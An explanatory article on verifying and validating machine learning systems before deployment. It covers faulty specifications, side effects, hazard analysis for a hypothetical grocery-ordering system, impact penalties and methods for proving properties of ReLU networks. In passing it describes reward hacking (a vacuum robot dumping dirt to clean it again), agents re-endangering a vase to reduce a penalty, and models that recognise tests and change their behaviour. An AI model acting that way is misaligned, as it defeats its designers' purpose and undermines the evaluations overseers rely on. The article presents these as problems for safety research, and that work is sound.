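# Verification and validation of machine learning systems before deployment

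## Verification, validation and what they are meant to show

Verification and validation are two kinds of check that engineers make on a system before they put it to use. Verification checks that the system meets its stated requirements. Validation checks that a system which meets its requirements also does what people need and causes no unacceptable harm. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm summarized verification as asking whether one is building the product right, and validation as asking whether one is building the right product. Textbooks still repeat these two questions. *Developing a Unified Verification and Validation Activity Standard at JPL* (2026), a paper on practice at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calls the distinction well established in systems engineering and counts both checks among the main steps in qualifying a system for operation.

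The two terms are used less consistently than the questions they stand for. Some software standards define validation as a final check against the written requirements, which Boehm would call verification. *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (2025) reports that some authors find the two questions too coarse, because engineers can verify or validate a requirements document as well as a finished system. The same paper treats both activities as ways of building knowledge about a system. On that view, engineers should ask what they learned from each check.

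### A program that meets its specification and is still wrong

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a faulty one. Someone wants a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires the output to be in increasing order. A verifier (here, software that proves properties of programs) proves that the code meets this specification for every possible input. But the verifier would also accept a program that always outputs an empty list, because an empty list has no items out of order. That program passes verification but fails validation. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. The verifier cannot catch this omission because it receives only the code and the specification, and neither states what the person originally wanted.

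Other mistakes of this sort are harder to spot. In another example from Amster and colleagues, the English requirement is to remove the front element of a list, but one wrong index makes the formal specification describe removing the last element. Their test set includes 182 such mismatches in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and all 182 pass. They come from a collection whose makers chose them for that property, so the figure does not indicate how often mismatches arise in ordinary work. It does show that a passing verdict does not rule them out.

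Software can close part of this gap. Amster and colleagues propose a method in which one language model translates the formal specification back into English without access to the original requirement, and a second model compares the two English texts. On the Dafny programs, the method caught 94.5% of the mismatches and accepted 91.7% of the faithful specifications. But the method assumes that the English requirement is correct. If the requirement's author overlooked something, it will be missing from both texts, and the comparison won't detect the omission.

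### Learned components

In the sorting example, a reader can inspect the program and see the empty list. A reader cannot do this with a learned component, which is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Many learned components are neural networks, and one common design uses rectified linear units, or ReLUs.

A ReLU network takes a list of numbers as its input (the brightness of each pixel in an image, say, or last month's sales of each product) and passes it through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and adds one further number, the bias. If the total is negative, the unit outputs zero; otherwise it outputs the total unchanged. In symbols, a layer with a matrix of weights W and a list of biases b turns its input x into

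max(0, Wx + b),

where the maximum applies to each entry separately. The next layer takes the result as its own input. The last layer usually omits the maximum, so that the network can output negative numbers as well.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units and one output, with every bias at zero. The hidden units compute h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the output is y = h₁ + h₂. For inputs of 3 and 5, h₁ is 0, h₂ is 2 and the output is 2. The network always outputs the distance between its inputs. Changing a single weight, so that y = h₁ − h₂, makes the network compute x₁ − x₂ instead, and the output for 3 and 5 becomes −2. If x₁ is the stock in a warehouse and x₂ is the demand, the first network outputs 2 for both a surplus and a shortage of two crates, while the second outputs 2 for the surplus and −2 for the shortage. The same program runs both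 networks, using a few lines that multiply, add and take a maximum.

The code of a learned component reveals very little about its behaviour. In a conventional program, a reader can look for the line that handles a given case. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, and large language models have billions of them. Nobody chooses these weights one by one. A training procedure starts from initial values, often random, and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. A person can still work out by hand the function computed by a network with two hidden units, but this becomes impractical as the number of units grows. Each unit is either on or off for a given input, and each combination of on and off gives its own linear formula, so a network with n hidden units can contain up to 2ⁿ formulas. For 300 units, that is up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

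### What a proof assumes

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the form of a verification theorem as "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For conventional software, φ can be short because it describes a computer whose workings the programmer knows. A robot or a trading system acts in a world that its designers know only in part, so the guarantee depends heavily on whether φ is true.

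A system's operational domain is the range of conditions in which people intend to use it, such as dry pavements in daylight for a delivery robot. A proof protects users only in the part of that domain where φ holds. A related problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a survey of accident risks in machine learning, give the example of a cleaning robot that learned its methods in an office and then works on a factory floor, where those methods might be dangerous. They single out bad decisions that are silent and unpredictable. A ReLU network can easily make silent ones, because its arithmetic raises no error on unfamiliar input. The small network above returns a number for a million and minus four just as it does for 3 and 5, whatever its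 training examples were.

Russell and colleagues describe two ways in which a verified system can still fail people. The assumptions φ may be false in the real world, so that the system violates the requirement ψ. Or the system may satisfy ψ and still behave in ways that people find highly undesirable, sometimes because φ is false and sometimes because ψ was wrong from the start. Their example of a wrong ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The requirement should have concerned the cleanliness of the floor. They argue that more proof will not fix this kind of error, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" against which to prove that ψ is adequate.

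Confidence is the probability that the evidence justifies assigning to a claim about a system. The φ and ψ form shows how much of it a proof can supply. If the proof is correct, unacceptable behaviour can occur only where φ is false or where ψ is inadequate, meaning that a system can satisfy it under φ and still do something unacceptable. Therefore

P(unacceptable behaviour) ≤ P(φ is false) + P(ψ is inadequate).

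If engineers put the first probability on the right at 5% and the second at 10%, the proof lets them be at least 85% confident that the system will behave acceptably. The proof supplies neither probability, so they can raise that figure only by learning more about the conditions of use or the requirements, not by finding a more elegant proof of the same theorem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, acknowledges the same limit when it describes formal verification as a complete guarantee "given specified assumptions".

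### Side effects

Requirements can be inadequate because they leave something out. A side effect is a consequence of a system's behaviour that its objective or specification does not cover, and it is adverse if it does harm. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. The reward depends only on the box, so if a vase of water stands on the quickest route, the robot will probably knock it over.

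The designers wrote an objective that covered only one aspect of the room, which gave everything else, including the vase, a value of zero. A system that optimises such an objective will sacrifice the rest for even a tiny gain. In the vase example the box is still delivered as intended, whereas the vacuum cleaner's trick fits what Amodei and colleagues call reward hacking, in which a machine scores well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose.

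Designers can penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but it might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify and penalise every possible disruption. They expect side effects to be harmful on average, since the existing state of a room may already reflect what people want and a disturbance tends to move the room away from that. They grant that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

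In the theorem's terms, ψ is the requirement that the box reach the far side, so a robot that breaks the vase on the way still satisfies ψ. Verification against ψ cannot distinguish that robot from one that avoids the vase. Engineers can extend ψ to rule out the harms they know about, and hazard analysis gives them a systematic way to find more, but someone has to think of each harm before it can be ruled out.

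### The argument for checking before deployment

The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* argues for doing both checks. Richard Mallah wrote it for the institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, as material for its 2017 conference on beneficial AI, and he borrowed heavily from the priorities paper by Russell and colleagues. The document describes verification as giving high-confidence assurance that a system satisfies a set of formal constraints, and validation as looking for undesirable behaviour or consequences in a system that already satisfies them. It discusses avoiding negative side effects as part of validation, which agrees with the vase example.

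A system needs both checks, because a well-chosen specification protects nobody if the system does not meet it, and a proof of compliance is useful only if the specification is sound. The evidence for verification comes mainly from conventional software. Both the Future of Life Institute and Russell and colleagues point to seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers checked it mathematically against a formal specification, which provides a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. Both also hope that engineers can prove guarantees about separate components and combine them into guarantees about a whole system.

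Learned components make this harder. The Future of Life Institute observes that their behaviour depends more on data than that of conventional software, so engineers need a proof about the trained model as well as one that they implemented the training algorithm correctly. Statistical learning theory offers a different guarantee, that a learned rule is probably approximately correct. Russell and colleagues object that such guarantees mostly cover unrealistic settings and, even there, require prohibitively large samples to mean much.

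The Future of Life Institute adds its own reservations to the argument, including that writing correct specifications can be harder than writing correct code. This problem has become more pressing since 2017 because language models now write much of the code. Amster and colleagues observe that the hard part of programming is moving towards knowing whether the result does what somebody asked for. When a model also writes the specification, a proof can be valid but cover a narrower property than the user wanted. Someone must also decide what good behaviour means in each field of use, which is partly an ethical decision that no current method of proof can settle.

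Testing does not fill the gap either. Programmers rely heavily on unit tests, which run a small piece of a program on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected one. The Future of Life Institute warns that these tests cannot provide assurance for AI agents, because there are far too many possible inputs to test exhaustively or even representatively. For example, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms. The institute still recommends unit tests because they catch some typical failures.

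Later statements from the field do not resolve these reservations. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* judged in 2025 that quantitative and formal methods could not yet give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, defines verification broadly enough to include qualitative justifications as well as guarantees. Test results can therefore count towards verification, but the same document warns that some models now recognise a test and change their behaviour in response.

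### Two claims about what the checks achieve

The argument supports the claim that verification and validation before deployment raise confidence that a system will not cause adverse side effects. A proof can rule out harms that the specification names and some that faulty code would have caused. Harms that nobody named are harder to rule out.

A check raises confidence in a system's safety only if a safe system is more likely to pass it than a harmful one. In terms of odds,

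odds of safety after a pass = odds before × P(pass if safe) / P(pass if harmful).

A proof that the box reaches the far side works equally well for careful and careless robots, so the ratio is 1 and the proof doesn't change the odds that the robot is careful. A trial in a furnished room that 95% of careful robots and 10% of careless ones would pass is more informative. Passing it multiplies those odds by 9.5, which raises an engineer's confidence that the robot is careful from 50% to about 90%. These figures are invented, but every later piece of evidence can be judged the same way, by how differently it would have come out if the system were harmful.

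A second claim is that planning algorithms are likely to behave incorrectly if organisations adopt them without verification and validation. Planning algorithms here are those whose output an organisation uses to forecast, price, schedule or allocate. *When good A.I. goes bad* (2018), an opinion piece from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, comes close to this claim when it calls validation "the key to avoiding algorithmic disaster". However, Amodei and colleagues remark that systems which only output recommendations to people typically have limited potential for harm compared with systems that control things directly. A planner who reads a forecast and discards it provides some protection, but how much depends on whether anyone reviews the output and whether a wrong forecast looks wrong.

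The second claim is stronger. Skipping a check leaves any existing errors in an algorithm for users to discover, but it does not add new ones. To show that incorrect behaviour is likely, one must know roughly how often unchecked planning algorithms are wrong and decide what counts as wrong. An algorithm may fail to meet its specification, or it may meet it exactly and still produce a plan that harms the organisation or people outside it.

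## Writing requirements that cover side effects

Before engineers can test or prove that a system follows an instruction to do no harm, they have to turn the instruction into statements that are definitely true or false of the system. They define the operational domain, list the hazards, derive requirements for the whole system, and then decide what the learned component must do to meet them.

A hypothetical grocery chain with 100 stores can illustrate how to write these requirements. Every night, a learned system reads each store's sales, stock and promotions and orders a quantity of every product. The managers' only target is that a product should stay in stock until closing time on 95% of days, averaged over all products and stores.

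### What the availability target leaves out

One large store sells 40 salads on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10, and throws away whatever is left at closing. If demand follows a bell curve, the store must order 57 salads a day to have enough on 95% of days. It then throws away about 17 of them, or 30%, on an average day. An order of 200 would meet the target even more reliably, and a checker that receives only availability figures would accept either order.

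The waste is a side effect, like the robot's broken vase, so information about it has to come from outside the objective. Amodei and colleagues describe avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the economists' term for harm to people outside a transaction. For the grocery chain, that suggests considering suppliers and the staff who unpack deliveries, as well as managers and customers.

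### From hazards to requirements

The operational domain comes first because a requirement means little until people know when it must hold. The chain might limit the system to products with at least eight weeks of sales history, and leave orders to store managers during strikes or floods. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends dividing the domain into a catalogue of scenarios. For the chain, these could include ordinary weeks, promotions, public holidays and heatwaves. Ideally the system also detects when it has left its domain, but a learned detector will sometimes be wrong.

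Engineers can list hazards with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other safety-critical fields. They work backwards from losses, which are events that somebody affected wants to avoid. A hazard is a condition that can lead to a loss, and they write a requirement to prevent or limit each hazard. If the loss is wasted food, for example, one hazard is ordering more short-life food than a store can sell, and the requirement limits such over-ordering. Engineers then ask what would happen if each control action were missing, wrong, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or cut short. This should reveal problems such as an order that arrives a day late.

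The last step is to decide how much of each requirement falls to the learned component. The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) advises engineers to consider the rest of the system here, since a conventional safeguard or a human check may reduce what the learned component has to guarantee. The chain's requirements might look like this:

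| Loss | Hazard | Requirement for the whole system | Share of the learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted food | Orders of short-life products exceed likely sales | No store throws away more than 3% of the value delivered to it | On past sales data, at most 20% of short-life products in each store remain unsold |
| Strain on suppliers | Orders swing from week to week | The total order to a supplier changes by at most 20% a week without two weeks' notice | None: a hand-written rule adjusts the order |
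| Unplanned overtime | A delivery is too large for the evening shift | Unpacking takes no more than the shift's 12 working hours | Orders for one store total at most 480 cases a night |

The overtime limit expresses a concern about staff as a number that a program can check. Twelve hours is 720 minutes, which allows 480 cases at a minute and a half each. The limit protects the staff only if a minute and a half is a fair estimate. For the waste limit, suppose that short-life products make up 10% of the range and of the value delivered, and that waste from everything else comes to 1% of all deliveries. If 20% of the short-life products remain unsold, they add another 2%, so total waste is 3% of deliveries.

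Writing down the waste limit exposes a conflict between waste and availability that managers might otherwise never have noticed. If the large store treated all its short-life products as it treats salads, with orders of 57, it would waste 4% of its deliveries. Orders of 45 would cut waste to about 2.6%, but the salads would then sell out on 31% of days. The chain can still reach its availability target, because 99% availability for all other products gives an average of 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 69 = 96%. Managers can then decide whether that is acceptable.

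### Asking the people affected

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) argues that people often call a harm from software unforeseeable when nobody looked for it. The researchers applied a modified STPA to a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. A language model proposed entries at each step, and the researchers supervised it and selected from its proposals. They ended up with 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost under two dollars. The analysis identified a hazard they would not otherwise have anticipated, that the chatbot might send hikers into ecologically sensitive areas or out in dangerous conditions.

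This single worked example shows that producing a long list of hazards takes little effort, but it doesn't show that the list is complete. The researchers designed safeguards for only three of the 50 hazards. A language model can also only guess what a supplier worries about, whereas the supplier knows, for example, how much notice a farm needs to hire pickers.

Asking people directly takes longer. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three machine learning systems. For one that sets insulin doses, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months. For image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. They define a loss as the violation of something a stakeholder values, so losses include harms much milder than injury. Hazards, however, must lie within the system boundary, which encloses whatever the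 designers have some control over. They compare this to a firm repairing a roof, which can put up fences on that roof but not on the neighbour's house.

The boundary is hard to draw. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), practitioners who examined STPA liked starting from stakeholders and losses, but some questioned how anyone could draw a control structure for ecological harms. The grocery chain has a similar difficulty because it does not control working hours on its suppliers' farms. It does control its own orders, and the 20% limit uses that control to protect the farm workers, who are outside the boundary.

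### "Change nothing else"

Another remedy is to list what the system may change and forbid it to change anything else. Software engineers have long wanted to write this into specifications. A conventional formal specification states what must be true before and after a procedure runs. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1993) observed in *"...And Nothing Else Changes"* that such specifications become long and hard to maintain because they have no simple way to express that everything unmentioned stays the same. They connected this with the frame problem, an older puzzle in artificial intelligence about how to represent everything an action leaves unchanged.

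If M is the set of variables that a procedure may change, the condition is

v(after) = v(before) for every named variable v outside M.

Borgida and his co-authors adapted research on the frame problem to state such conditions compactly. Roughly, the specification lists everything that could explain a change in each variable, and any change without a listed explanation is a violation. Writing these lists also helps specifiers notice what they have left out.

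The chain could allow its system to change only the order quantities in the database. This would prevent the system from editing the product range to raise average availability by dropping the products that most often sell out. A program can detect any change to the range, because the range is a named variable and only software changes it.

But the condition covers only what the specification names, so it misses overtime on a supplier's farm, which the chain's database doesn't record. The chain can't solve this by naming more things and requiring them to stay constant, because some quantities, such as the amount of food in a store's bins, are bound to change from day to day. Engineers need to set limits on such quantities, and to do that they have to know about the harm the limits are meant to prevent.

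### Penalties for impact in general

Researchers have also tried to prevent side effects without listing harms. They work with reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The designer subtracts a penalty from the reward when the agent disturbs its environment. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that most proposals have the same three parts: a baseline, usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing; a measure of how far the agent has departed from that baseline; and a weight, λ, for the penalty.

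*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposed a measure called relative reachability, which is the average reduction in how easily the agent can reach each possible state of the environment, compared with a baseline state. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred.

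Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward that the agent could still expect under that goal after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

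Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the original reward. Suppose that the grocery system has two auxiliary goals, stocking ice cream and stocking flowers, each worth 10 if it orders nothing tonight. A huge salad order fills the cold store and reduces the value of the flower goal to 4. The penalty is 6, and dividing by 20 gives 0.3. With λ at 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the system loses 0.2 of reward.

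The idea is that an action that damages the ability to pursue many goals probably also damages what people really want. In five small simulated grids, each designed to elicit a different mistake, the full method achieved the best outcome in all five, relative reachability in three, and an ordinary agent in two. Turner and colleagues attribute the improvement over relative reachability mainly to the choice of baseline and to penalising gains in ability as well as losses.

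The method also worked in a far larger environment, though less evenly. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it in a game with billions of states and measured how much the agent disturbed patterns that its reward ignored. On one task, the penalty cut side effects to 39% of an ordinary agent's while the reward rose by 11%. On another, it removed only a quarter of them. A crude penalty for any change from the starting state did much better there, but it slowed the agent's progress on the task.

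Some known failures come from the choice of baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent may interfere with what other people are doing. In one of Krakovna's grids, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent that has earned its reward for rescuing a vase may put the vase back in danger to reduce the penalty. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes both incentives, but Lindner and colleagues note that it also removes the incentive to undo harmful steps, so an agent that opens a door on its way out has no reason to close it. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash, and if the grocery system does nothing, shelves will be empty within days.

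The weight λ is also hard to set. In the small grids, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task, because the penalty for finishing exceeded the reward. Lindner and colleagues warn that if designers lower λ until the agent starts to act, the useful range can be so narrow that the agent goes straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

A penalty on the size of an impact also does not depend on whether the impact is bad. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The penalty may favour a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Similarly, a penalty on the weight of discarded food would favour throwing away one kilogram of beef over two kilograms of lettuce. Attainable utility preservation might not penalise the discarded food at all, because once a lorry has emptied the bins,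 the store can pursue nearly every goal as well as before, unless one of the auxiliary goals concerns landfill.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers and adjusts λ after each observed outcome, because the original method offers no principled way to set λ and no guarantee about how often harm occurs. An impact penalty would add little for the grocery chain, because hazard analysis produced all three of the chain's limits and a "change nothing else" condition protects the product range. A general penalty is more useful for an agent whose surroundings are too varied for anyone to list the hazards.

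### Requirements with and without a formula

Some requirements translate directly into mathematics. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, describe these as relations that must hold between a network's inputs and outputs. If f(x) is the order that the system places for a product on input x, the chain could require:

- **Bounds.** Every order is zero or more, and a store's orders add up to at most 480 cases.
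- **Monotonicity.** If x′ differs from x only in showing more stock on the shelf, then f(x′) ≤ f(x).
- **Robustness.** If x′ differs from x only in yesterday's recorded sales, and by at most one unit, then f(x′) and f(x) differ by at most two units.

Each of these is a claim about the network alone, for every input in a stated set. The 3% waste limit also depends on what customers buy. The chain can define the limit exactly, but before release it can check the limit only against past or simulated sales.

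Other requirements have no formula. A car's braking system may need to recognise pedestrians, but nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show one. The National Academies describe the same difficulty in specifying that an image contains a car. The AMLAS guidance uses "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and the explicit requirements engineers work with. The grocery chain would face this gap if it wanted the system to choose a suitable substitute for a sold-out product.

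One option is to replace the concept with a measurable stand-in. The AMLAS guidance starts from the requirement that a car 50 metres from a crossing identify pedestrians in their correct positions, and turns it into measurable rules. For example, the box that the network draws around a person may be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. Positions must be correct to within 5 pixels, and the network must detect whether a person is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Such figures depend on human labels, which can be wrong. In a study of eye disease cited in the guidance, the same model's measured errors fell by 30% when three specialists settled each label by discussion instead of majority vote. The figures also count all mistakes of the same kind equally, although reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is far more dangerous than reading it as 30.

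Engineers can also specify the data. The National Academies call the training examples the specification of a learned component, and add that it will always be incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every input. Requirements can at least state which conditions and groups of people the examples must cover. The AMLAS guidance mentions a model for predicting acute kidney failure whose training data came 93.6% from men, although doctors would use it for women too. A requirement to balance the data by sex would have exposed this before training.

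If neither approach gives enough assurance, the engineers can reduce the demands on the learned component by adding a second sensor or a human check, or by restricting the operational domain. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the AMLAS process, which requires 34 pieces of evidence, to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking. A more ambitious proposal is to prove safety against a mathematical model of the world, but the difficulty then lies in building an accurate model.

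### How a faulty specification shows itself

Suppose the grocery chain releases its system and every test continues to pass, but customers of its small stores complain that fresh food often sells out by evening. One such store sells 4 salads a day on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Ordering 5 would give the same 69% availability as in the large store, but about 28% of the salads would remain unsold because a small store's sales vary more relative to their average. To stay within the 20% limit, the system orders 4, and the salads sell out on about half of all days.

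If 20 of the 100 stores are like this, their short-life products make up only 2% of the chain's average, and availability falls from 96% to 95.6%. The system still meets the availability target and all three side-effect requirements. But people who have no car and no other shop nearby find the shelf empty every second evening. The waste limit, which the chain wrote to prevent one side effect, has caused another. The AMLAS guidance warns more generally that relying too heavily on a single measure tends to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but still behave in unintended ways.

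The chain could have noticed this earlier. The National Academies suggest having several teams write requirements independently and treating agreement between them as a sign that the requirements are valid. A team that included a small-store manager might well have asked for a minimum level of fresh food in every store. The AMLAS guidance recommends that experts in the field review the requirements, or that engineers build a simulated system that obeys them and observe what happens. A simulation of the grocery chain would have shown the empty shelves, but only if someone looked at the results store by store instead of just the average.

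After release, engineers can compare each complaint with the written requirements. If the behaviour breaks a requirement, the system is at fault and the tests missed it. If the behaviour meets them all, the specification is faulty, and training the system to meet it more closely will not help. Store managers who keep overriding the system's orders provide similar evidence, often sooner than customers do. In this case, the chain could require 69% availability for short-life products in every store. It would then have to let the small stores throw away about 3.8% of their deliveries, so the managers must decide whether the fuller shelves are worth the extra waste.

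## Proving properties of a trained network

Once a requirement has a formula, engineers can try to prove that a trained network meets it. They choose a set X of inputs and a property ψ of the output, and ask whether

ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X.

For the grocery chain, X could contain every combination of sales, stock and promotions in the operational domain, and ψ could be the condition that a store's orders total at most 480 cases. Unlike a test, which checks one night's data at a time, a proof covers all of X, including combinations that no store has recorded.

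Most verifiers instead search for a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) calls this the dual problem. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the property is false and the engineers have a specific input to investigate. If it rules out every x in X, the property holds.

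A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier always reaches a definite answer, given enough time and memory, while an incomplete one sometimes returns "unknown". Soundness matters more, because an "unknown" leaves the property undecided, whereas a false proof could lead engineers to release a faulty system.

The property researchers study most is local robustness, where X contains every input within a small distance ε of one recorded input and ψ requires the network to give all of them the same classification. The chain's own robustness and monotonicity requirements are more demanding because they compare two inputs that can lie anywhere in the domain, so the verifier must reason about two copies of the network together. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that VNN-LIB,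 the standard language for verification questions, could not directly express comparisons like these until version 2.0, released that year.

Verifying a network does not require understanding what it computes. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) present two networks with the same structure and three hidden units each. One has weights of 1, 0 and −1 and returns the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13 and computes nothing recognisable, but the same methods apply to both.

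### A proof worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. It computes

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂,

h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂),

y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ measure how far yesterday's sales and temperature were from normal, and y is the number of extra crates a store orders. The claim is that y ≤ 2.5 for every input.

The method that needs the least computation records the smallest and largest value that each unit could take. Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. These bounds are correct but too loose to settle the claim. For y to reach 4, z₁ and z₂ would both have to equal 2, but z₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and z₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. The intervals don't record that x₂ has the same value in both.

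A tighter method bounds each ReLU by a straight line and so keeps that information. Between z = −2 and z = 2, the graph of max(0, z) never rises above the line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), which means that h ≤ (z + 2)/2. Adding the two bounds gives

y ≤ (z₁ + 2)/2 + (z₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This time x₂ cancels, but the result is still above 2.5 because the line overestimates the ReLU. At z = 0, for example, the line gives 1, while the ReLU gives 0.

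To remove the overestimate, the verifier can consider separately the cases in which each ReLU is on or off:

| Case | Output | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | y = 2x₁ | 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0 | y = x₁ + x₂ | at most 2 |
| z₁ < 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | y = x₁ − x₂ | at most 2 |
| z₁ < 0 and z₂ < 0 | y = 0 | 0 |

These cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 2 and the claim is true. The input (1, 0) gives exactly 2, so it would have been a counterexample if the claim had been y ≤ 1.9.

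The verifier could have needed only three cases if it had split on z₁ first. When z₁ is negative, h₁ is 0, and the straight-line bound on h₂ gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 ≤ 2, which settles this case without splitting on the second ReLU. When z₁ is positive or zero, the same calculation gives only y ≤ 3, so the verifier has to split again. Alternating between bounding and splitting in this way is called branch and bound. A network with hundreds of ReLUs has far too many cases to check one by one, so the method works only if good bounds settle most cases early, before they are split further.

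### Solvers for exact answers

One way to organise the search is to give the whole problem to a solver. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) points out that, apart from its activations, a ReLU network consists of linear equations, which standard linear programming handles easily. The activations make the problem hard because each one adds an either-or choice.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions has a solution. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an SMT solver that extends simplex, the classic algorithm for linear constraints, with special support for ReLUs. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the main idea is to let the input and output of a ReLU be inconsistent temporarily. In the small network, the solver might reach z₁ = −1 and h₁ = 2, and then change one to fit the other. It splits a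 ReLU into its on and off cases only when necessary. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes the method as sound and complete, and explains that it can often safely disregard many of the activations.

The test case for Reluplex was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system uses 45 networks, each with five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, 300 ReLUs in six layers, and five outputs. Each output is the score for one possible piece of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. The researchers wrote ten properties. One is that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods could verify. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

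ACAS Xu has since become a standard benchmark. The 2026 competition used 186 combinations of network and property, with a time limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools settled all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47. The overall winner found many of the proofs in about two seconds each.

Mixed-integer programming is another exact approach. It represents each ReLU by a switch d that must be 0 or 1. For a ReLU whose input lies between −2 and 2, the constraints are

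h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2d and h ≤ z + 2(1 − d).

The constraints force h = z when d = 1 and h = 0 when d = 0. The solver finds the largest y that satisfies all of them. If d can take any value between 0 and 1, the last two constraints add up to 2h ≤ z + 2, which is the straight-line bound from the worked example. Mixed-integer solvers use such relaxations to rule out combinations of switches that cannot give the largest y.

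Both approaches can become very slow. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, note that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof encodes 3-SAT, a hard kind of logic puzzle, as a network, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle. In the worst case, the running time of complete verifiers grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Particular networks can be much easier to verify. Four tools solved all 100 of the encoded puzzles in the 2026 competition, which had up to 100 variables each.

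Exact solvers are a good choice for a network with a few hundred ReLUs, or for the last stage of a proof, after faster methods have shown that most ReLUs are always on or always off.

### Following a whole set of inputs

Abstract interpretation, a technique first developed for conventional programs, runs the network on a set of inputs instead of a single one. The result is a set that contains every possible output. If that set lies entirely within the allowed range, the property holds.

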